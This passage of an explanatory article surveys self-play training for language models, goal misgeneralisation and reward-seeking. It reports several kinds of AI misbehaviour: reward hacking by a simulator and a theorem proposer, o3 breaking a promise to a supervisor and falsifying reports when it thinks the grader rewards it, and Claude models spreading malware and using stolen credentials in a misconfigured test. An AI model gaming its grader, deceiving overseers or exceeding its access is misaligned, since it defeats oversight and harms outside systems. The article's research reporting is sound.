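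Once running, this process doesn't need a person to build the world, set the tasks or score the attempts, although people did calibrate the scoring instructions against a small set of human judgements. Google DeepMind adds in its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), that one version's experience can help train the next. The company singles out self-improvement as an ability that needs responsible development, and it gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

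### A simulator that praised itself

Some world models predict text instead of images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what software would return after each action. It can simulate a computer terminal, a search engine and five other kinds of environment, and it learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions.

In the last stage of training, the simulator itself learned by predicting responses, which another language model judged on qualities such as factual accuracy and realism. The simulator learned to put praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This reward hacking raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. An agent practising in such a simulator might have received false reports that its actions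 had worked.

The Qwen Team made three changes:

- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it either full marks or none. These checks made up a tenth of the reward.
- The judge's instructions required an exact match for content with one right answer, such as the result of a calculation. Praise there earned nothing.
- The judge saw only the predicted response, without the reasoning that the simulator had written before it.

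The finished simulator was still far from exact. Its larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 in a comparison with real responses, narrowly the highest of the models tested, but only 37.8 on search results.

Even so, agents could learn useful skills from it. The Qwen Team trained agents to use software tools in the simulator, then gave them two tests with real tools:

| Training in the simulator | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
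|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| With control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified what the imaginary databases contained and when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results. Without them, the Qwen Team found no meaningful gain, which it attributes to the simulator's lack of information about the environment it was imitating. The tests used real tools, so tricks that work only in the simulator can't fully explain the improvement in the last row.

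For web search, the Qwen Team had the simulator invent worlds, each based on a database of fictional but consistent facts. An agent could not answer from memory, because the facts existed nowhere else, and it was less likely to mistake them for real ones later. On a real search test that involves collecting facts into tables, this training raised an agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6.

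Agents also learned different habits from the two kinds of training. The simulator was instructed to leave complete answers out of its search results, so agents trained in it went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. Agents trained with the live search engine dropped to 1.5, because the results often contained enough information.

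## Can language models improve by self-play, and why does it sometimes collapse?

Self-play with language models needs a substitute for the result of a game, because no rule decides which of two essays wins. A program can run code and compare the output with the model's answer, or check each step of a formal proof. These checks are reliable but work only for code and formal mathematics. For other tasks, a second model can mark the answers, or the system can ask the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Both methods can reward wrong answers, and a model trained on marks may learn only what earns high marks, as happened when Qwen-AgentWorld's simulator praised itself. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), found that most research has stayed with tasks whose answers a program can check.

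An early method, SPIN, relied on reference answers instead. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In SPIN, a model competes with its own previous version. The old version answers a fixed set of questions, and the new one trains to favour the reference answers over the old version's answers, then becomes the next opponent. The average score on a public set of tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. But the model stops learning once its answers look just like the reference answers, so SPIN can't take it beyond its examples. Later methods drop the reference answers and have the model invent the tasks too.

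### Absolute Zero, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both propose and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model can practise on it in three ways:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
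- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given a few examples, such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5, and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

Training repeats these steps:

1. **Propose.** The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. **Check.** Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program fails, uses packages that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the right answer.
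3. **Solve.** The model attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. **Reward.** A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the network using the rewards from both roles.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns:

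r = 1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1

Harder tasks earn the proposer more, as long as the solver succeeds at least once. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one solved in six earns 0.25. If the solver has probability p of succeeding on each of eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

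The check for repeatable outputs is cheap but not strict. A program that returns 0 or 1 at random passes it half the time.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returned its input unchanged. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 in maths, although it had practised only on programs. It scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on tasks that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

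The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice tasks. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and the gains depended on which model was used. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, while a method that used human-selected maths problems raised the same model's score by 4.5.

Most of the gain came from practising on checked tasks, and learning to propose better tasks contributed little. In a test on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8, and rewarding only the solver raised it to 45.4. However, because one network plays both roles, training the solver also changes the proposer.

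The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, including a statement that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged such statements. One example isn't enough to tell whether self-play made them more common, or whether they were connected to what the model would do.

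### When the most common answer counts as right

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the need to run code. They made two copies of a model, a proposer that writes maths questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as right. If m is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns the following, minus a penalty for repetitive questions:

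r = 1 − 2 · |m − ½|

The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers match, 0.4 if eight match, and 0 if all ten match. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers matched, and it earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the earlier majority answer.

The average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by about 6.5 points over three rounds, but models of every size got worse with more rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the larger model's score then fell from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost where it had started. With a modified method designed to keep the questions varied, the score rose through all five rounds and reached 52.6.

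Agreement among a model's answers is a good guide to correctness when its errors differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes each particular error less than 10% of the time, its most common answer will usually be right. If a misconception produces the same error half the time, the most common answer will usually be wrong. R-Zero trains its proposer to generate questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and these are probably also the questions where a vote is least reliable.

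*Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about video, calculated that majority voting would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. It used answers computed by running code instead. The error rate may be lower for maths questions.

Training can also make a model's answers less varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked policy entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. This entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, though more slowly when the proposer was frozen. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to stabilise the R-Zero loop by showing the proposer a few human examples and mixing human tasks into the training.

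### A valid theorem can still be useless practice

A reliable checker doesn't solve every problem with self-play. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They gave it 3,323 theorems. For each one it had not yet solved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and a solver made eight attempts at both.

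Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. This is a copy of the starting model that doesn't learn during self-play. It scores each new theorem for how clear it is and how relevant it is to the unsolved one. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but drops to 0 if every attempt fails or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the solver proves two new theorems, one clear and relevant and the other convoluted, in two of eight attempts each, so R_solve is 0.75 for both. If the Guide scores them 0.8 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.075.

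When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began writing long theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals. The solver had more theorems to practise on but learned less from them. The proofs were valid, so the proposer was hacking the reward, which measured a theorem's difficulty but not whether it was useful practice.

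Bailey and colleagues estimate, though, that the model would still eventually solve 65.5% of the original theorems without the Guide, compared with 67.1% with it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Basing new theorems on unsolved ones seems to have mattered more. With neither feature, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Freezing the proposer worked better than removing both features, but the solver soon mastered the kind of theorems the frozen proposer wrote, as happened in *Search Self-play*.

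After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model had an advantage, because it had trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, while the larger one made four. Still, the smaller model also made many attempts when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its success rate levelled off about 7% lower than with self-play.

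The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Under a different training rule, the solver's attempts became so alike that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

### Tasks without a right answer

G-Zero, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, designed for open-ended writing as well as reasoning, uses neither a checker nor a judge. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers with and without the hint. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely the hint makes the solver's original answer:

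δ = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | q, a₍<t₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<t₎) ]

Here q is the question, h is the hint, and aₜ is the t-th of the T tokens (words or pieces of words) in the unhinted answer. π is the probability the solver assigns to that token, based on the tokens before it, a₍<t₎. If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. δ stays near 0 when the hint contains nothing new to the solver.

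The solver then trains to prefer its hinted answers, so that it can write similar ones without the hint. The paper reports gains of 3.74 points on a test of following instructions and 5.21 on competition maths problems. But δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer improves, so a confident but wrong hint could score well. The paper's theoretical guarantee depends on such cases being rare.

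Another model can be an unreliable judge. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. Without a scoring guide, GPT-5.1 preferred the right response 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%. With a guide, both reached 75%, which still leaves many errors for a solver to exploit.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained the judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answers to the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer well. It also learns to prefer answers built from smaller subtasks to answers written in one go. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two. Both rules seem reasonable on average, but nothing checks that they hold for a particular pair of answers.

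| Method | Source of tasks | What the solver learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | A fixed set of questions | Reference answers | Can't go beyond the reference answers |
| Absolute Zero | Programs the model invents | The output of the code | Needs tasks with repeatable outputs |
| R-Zero | Maths questions the model invents | The most common of ten answers | Counts shared errors as right |
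| Self-Guided Self-Play | Simpler versions of unsolved theorems | A proof checker | Valid theorems can be useless practice |
| G-Zero | Questions with hints | Its own hinted answers | A hint can make an answer worse |
| J-Zero | Tasks the model invents | Scores from a judge that also learns | The judge's rules may not hold |

### Seven versions of the same loop

These methods differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes collapse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the loop at a time, focusing on which tasks to admit to training and how to reward the answers.

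A 4-billion-parameter model played both roles. In the coding task, it wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. A second task used an invented language that the model could not have seen before. The language had 15 operations, and every valid expression evaluated to exactly one whole number.

The filter allowed a Python program into training only if it ran and gave the same output twice; without the filter, any response in a readable format could enter. The solver's reward was based on either the true output or agreement among 16 answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, and failure was judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had supplied.

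| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Coding accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
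| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Coding accuracy rose to about 0.7 with the filter, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement, but fell below 0.01 without it, whatever the reward.

The agreement reward is the share of the 16 answers that match:

r = k/16, where k is the number of matching answers, including the answer itself

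Suppose 12 of 16 answers share the same error, three are right, and one has a different error. If each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it, the shared error gets 0.75, the right answer 0.19, and the other error 0.06. Training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which is 0.60, so it makes the shared error more likely and the right answer less likely. Once all 16 answers share the error, each gets the average reward of 1, and the task gives the solver no training signal.

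Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In the example above, the gap is 0.60 − 3/16, or about 0.41. In the unfiltered coding runs that used the agreement reward, the gap reached almost 1.0 within about 200 steps, which means the answers were nearly unanimous and nearly all wrong.

The filter probably helps because, when a program has one fixed output, sixteen careful attempts to work it out should reach the same answer, while mistakes are more likely to differ. If a program crashes or has no fixed output, agreement can only come from a tendency the attempts share.

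Rewarding the solver for the true output failed for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run, for example because it depended on the order in which Python listed the items in a set. The solver could not learn to predict these outputs. The small language had no such programs, and solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53. The finding that no reward prevents collapse without a filter therefore applies to the Python task but not to the small language.

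### Why checking the proposer against the truth made things worse

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner on the coding task when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer checked against the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's 16 answers converge more easily. The agreement reward then reinforces the shared answer whether or not it is right, because the true output affects which tasks the solver sees but not which answers are rewarded.

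The proposer's reward may also contribute. It equals 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task on which all the answers share the same error earns the maximum of 1. Training would then lead the proposer to produce more such tasks. Absolute Zero avoids this by giving the proposer no reward when the solver always fails. Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The paradox is about the speed of collapse, since both kinds of proposer ended with coding accuracy below 0.01. In the small language, the solver finished at 0.38 when its proposer used the true output, compared with 0.18 with the other kind of proposer. With the filter on, pairing the solver with a proposer that used the true output worked well in both tasks.

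### A small leak and a late failure

Filters used in practice sometimes make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues let through a set share of the coding tasks that failed the check, from 0% to 100%. They based the proposer's reward on the claimed output and the solver's reward on agreement.

At 5% leakage, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate coding tests fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

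The two measures diverge partly because they cover different tasks. The training measure includes the leaked tasks, where the solver can earn a reward for agreeing without being right. The test contains only valid programs, which the model can still learn to handle as long as it has enough good examples. Pu and colleagues think reusing earlier tasks also helps keep the model stable, but say they have no full explanation.

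The leakage rate can understate how bad the training data is. Suppose 80 of every 100 proposed programs fail the check. With 5% leakage, four of them get in alongside the 20 valid ones, so 17% of the admitted tasks are bad. With 40% leakage, 32 get in, and bad tasks outnumber good ones. The admitted tasks also affect what the proposer writes next. According to Pu and colleagues, this feedback makes self-play more sensitive to filter errors than training on a fixed set of tasks.

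A developer who tracked only average accuracy across a mix of tasks would have missed the collapse. At 40% leakage, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting level, even though the model could no longer do the task it had practised.

Even a small leak may do harm. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start and scored 0.668. The difference between the two leaky runs could reflect the timing of the leak or ordinary variation between runs.

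### The ceiling in stable runs

Learning eventually stopped even with a perfect filter. In the run that used the true output for both rewards, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by training on stored problems, and levelled off at about step 440.

By the end of the strict-filter run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering training. Loosening the filter did not help, because there were too few new tasks of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks or planning the order of tasks better. The loop ran out of useful practice within a few hundred steps, which is far from runaway improvement, though this was one fairly small model on a narrow task.

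Other methods also reach limits. Yu and colleagues trained two maths models on the models' own best guesses at the answers. Over three rounds, one improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or made them worse. However, the limit depends on the method, since the theorem-proving model was still improving after 200 rounds.

### Self-play from random programs

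In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used self-play much earlier in a model's development, during pretraining. At this stage, a language model normally learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They replaced the text with the output of programs written by a second model, and both models started with random weights.

The proposer, which Cowsik and colleagues call the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. The language has only a few instructions but can in principle express any computation. Each program produces a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, so the sequence itself supplies the right answers. Cowsik and colleagues designed the language so that every program runs and stops with an output of limited length, which means this loop doesn't need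 the kind of filter that Pu and colleagues tested.

The difficulty is choosing useful sequences. If the generator earned a reward whenever the learner predicted badly, it could just produce random bytes, which are always hard to predict and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues reward it instead for sequences that would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been moving:

r = | g · d |

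Here g is the gradient, which shows how a new sequence would change each of the learner's weights, and d is how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. (The full formula also rescales each weight.) Suppose the learner has only two weights and has recently moved by (1, 0). A sequence with gradient (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5, while a noisy one with gradient (0, 0.9) scores 0. A sequence that the learner already predicts well also scores low, because its gradient is near zero.

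The learner then had to predict real text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had never trained on any of them. Its errors fell predictably as training used more computing, following a curve of the form:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the average prediction error and C is the amount of computing. A and α describe how the error falls, and E is the level it approaches but never goes below. If α were 0.1, for example, using ten times as much computing would remove about a fifth of the gap between L and E.

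Errors fell much faster with self-play than with programs drawn at random from the same language. By round 512, the generator had found programs that produced Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Random sampling produced none in 164 million programs. The learner could also work out some new tasks from examples, and with enough examples it could reverse strings with almost perfect accuracy.

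Unlike the proposer in Pu and colleagues' stable runs, this generator kept producing useful material. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from progressively longer stretches of the generator's training, and the longer stretches gave better results. The generator had a vast range of programs to explore, and its reward favoured sequences that helped the learner make progress. It also revised earlier successes and reused old programs. Any of these might explain the difference, but so might the learner's starting point, since a model with random weights has much more left to learn.

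The two results are also compatible, because a predictable improvement can still approach a limit. According to Cowsik and colleagues, programs can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but not particular facts about the world. A model could not learn the capital of France from invented sequences, so E remains above what it could reach with real text. Sequences from a hand-designed grammar, which are also artificial, prepared models better than self-play did for text and code, although self-play did better on images, music and speech.

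All of the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the curve may not hold at the size of ordinary language models. Cowsik and colleagues also used real web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though not to train the models' weights.

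## Do habits learned in a simulation carry over to the real world?

Cowsik and colleagues trained models only on invented sequences of bytes, yet the models learned a skill that helped them predict real text and DNA. The drones that learned to race in simulation also kept their skill on a real track.

A learner can pick up a narrow trick that works only because of some feature of its training environment. Box surfing in hide-and-seek is an example. It would be mostly harmless outside the simulation because it wouldn't work there.

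A third possibility is that the learner carries over a goal, meaning a result that its behaviour keeps steering towards even when circumstances change. A bad goal is more worrying than a bad trick. A learner that relies on a trick fails when the trick stops working, but a learner with a goal may use any skill it has to find another way to reach it.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learner can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates new levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help.

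Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then stopped training and put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The rules "go to the coin" and "go right" produced the same moves and earned the same 10 points in every training level. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network using only its actions and rewards, so training could not distinguish between the two rules, and the network learned whichever was easier. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is simpler, or when the network makes progress towards it more often.

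Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Unlike a learner that hacks its reward, the CoinRun agent scored badly, and its reward matched exactly what its designers wanted, so rewriting the reward would not have helped.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. For a path τ that the agent takes through a new environment, goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and, on average,

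p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of that path if something pursuing one of a range of possible goals produced it, and p_device(τ) is its probability if a policy with no goal produced it. They calculated both in a small grid world. A policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

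Counting coins alone can be misleading. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding hazards better.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. To use this remedy, though, designers have to notice which things always occur together in training, just as engineers who randomise a physics simulator have to know what to vary.

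Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that learned a different wrong goal in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

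### Does a network need a goal inside it?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed one way for a network to have its own goal in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A learning algorithm, which they call the base optimiser, is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. Most networks it produces just turn inputs into outputs, but a network could also learn to run its own search, in which it considers possible actions, scores them against an internal objective and picks the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

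The reward shapes this internal objective only indirectly, because training selects networks by how they behave in training. In CoinRun, an agent searching for ways to reach the right-hand wall would have passed every training level. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the internal objective to match the intended one. If they don't match, the network could find new ways to pursue the wrong objective in situations that training never covered.

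A learned optimiser develops its search during training. AlphaZero is not one, because people wrote its search and specified what counts as winning.

One objection is that the theory assumes an internal structure nobody has shown to be necessary. A network could play CoinRun using many habits, such as jumping at gaps and otherwise running right, without representing an objective or comparing plans. Langosco and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation can happen without a learned optimiser, and they don't present their agents as examples of one.

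One experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the CoinRun agent had no single goal. The training method, PPO, produces both a policy and a value function, and the two seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin. The value function gave its highest ratings to positions beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been aiming for those positions, the agent should have stayed by the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials.

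That result comes from a small agent trained on one game, so it doesn't rule out learned optimisers in larger models. It does show that "the agent wants to go right" can predict behaviour well without accurately describing the network. For language models, researchers can test whether behaviour changes when a model's beliefs about its reward change, without first settling how the model works internally.

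### Following the grader

Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, separates it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward hacking describes what a model does, while reward-seeking describes why. Either can occur without the other:

| | Unintended behaviour that scores well | Intended behaviour |
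|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what will score well | Fakes a passing test because it expects a higher score | Leaves the test alone because it expects a grader to catch it |
| Doesn't reason about the score | The CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon | Solves the task as asked |

The model in the top right-hand cell shows its designers no sign of trouble, but it may behave differently if its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

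In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to detect such a model. A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers, just as going right looked the same as going to the coin. The experiment separates them:

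1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, and train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies programming tasks that don't mention the preferences.
4. Compare how often they use each style.

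The styles have no right answer. One choice, for example, is between single and double quotation marks. If R is the share of solutions that use double quotes, the measure is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

If the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the shares to log-odds, so that changes still show up in a style the model already uses nearly all the time. Giving users the opposite preference matters because a model that knew only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, as happened in early experiments.

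To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

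A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so after training on documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
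|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

### Can a trick turn into a goal?

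Learning to cheat on one kind of test may change how a model behaves on others. Højmark and colleagues looked at two models that others had trained to hack their rewards. On a question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Coding style had nothing to do with the original hacks, which suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders in general, though by very different amounts.

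Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) addresses a broader version of this question. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

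Inoculation prompting reduces the effect. Developers state in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable in that setting, so using it no longer means disobeying them. The model may still learn the hack, but it is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. The reason is unclear, because this was a small course project and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways.

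### More variety can help or hurt

In CoinRun, training on more varied levels fixed the agent's habit of going right, because that habit failed in the new levels. Variety may not fix reward-seeking, and may even make it more likely, because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy wherever there is a grader.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The paper introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups.

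A simpler model, in *Physics of RL*, makes the reasoning easier to follow. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't:

expected reward = p · S + (1 − p) · L

Let p be the chance that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning, S the average reward when it does, and L the average reward when it doesn't. L reflects "local" skill, which is what the AI has learned about this particular task. Under the mathematical model's assumptions, if reward-seeking and local skill are equally easy to learn, training increases reward-seeking in proportion to p(1 − p)(S − L) and local skill in proportion to (1 − p)L(1 − L).

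Suppose reward-seeking is rare but useful at first, with p = 0.01, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.002, and the push towards local skill is about 0.24, or 120 times as strong. In a single environment, the model will probably learn the task before it learns to think about the reward. Once L catches up with S, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

With the same amount of training spread over 100 environments, each local skill gets a hundredth of the practice if local skills don't transfer, which reduces its push to about 0.0024. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, practice in every environment counts towards it, so its push stays at 0.002. The two then start out at nearly the same speed. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs before it can overtake local skills.

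The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. Many useful skills, such as arithmetic, also work across environments and would benefit from variety in the same way. *Physics of RL* presents its results as a hypothesis from a toy model, and real training doesn't divide attempts as neatly as the model does.

All of this research concerns reinforcement learning in general. The same pressure might arise in self-play if the proposer kept inventing new kinds of task, because that would add variety, but these studies did not test this.

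### Tests with an open boundary

Habits learned in a simulation can have real effects even during testing if the test environment is connected to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

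In one case described by The Decoder, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public site from which programmers download Python code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into more of the company's systems. In its written reasoning, the model had called publishing the package on the internet "NOT okay", but it went on to conclude that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026.

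Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no others of similar or greater severity.

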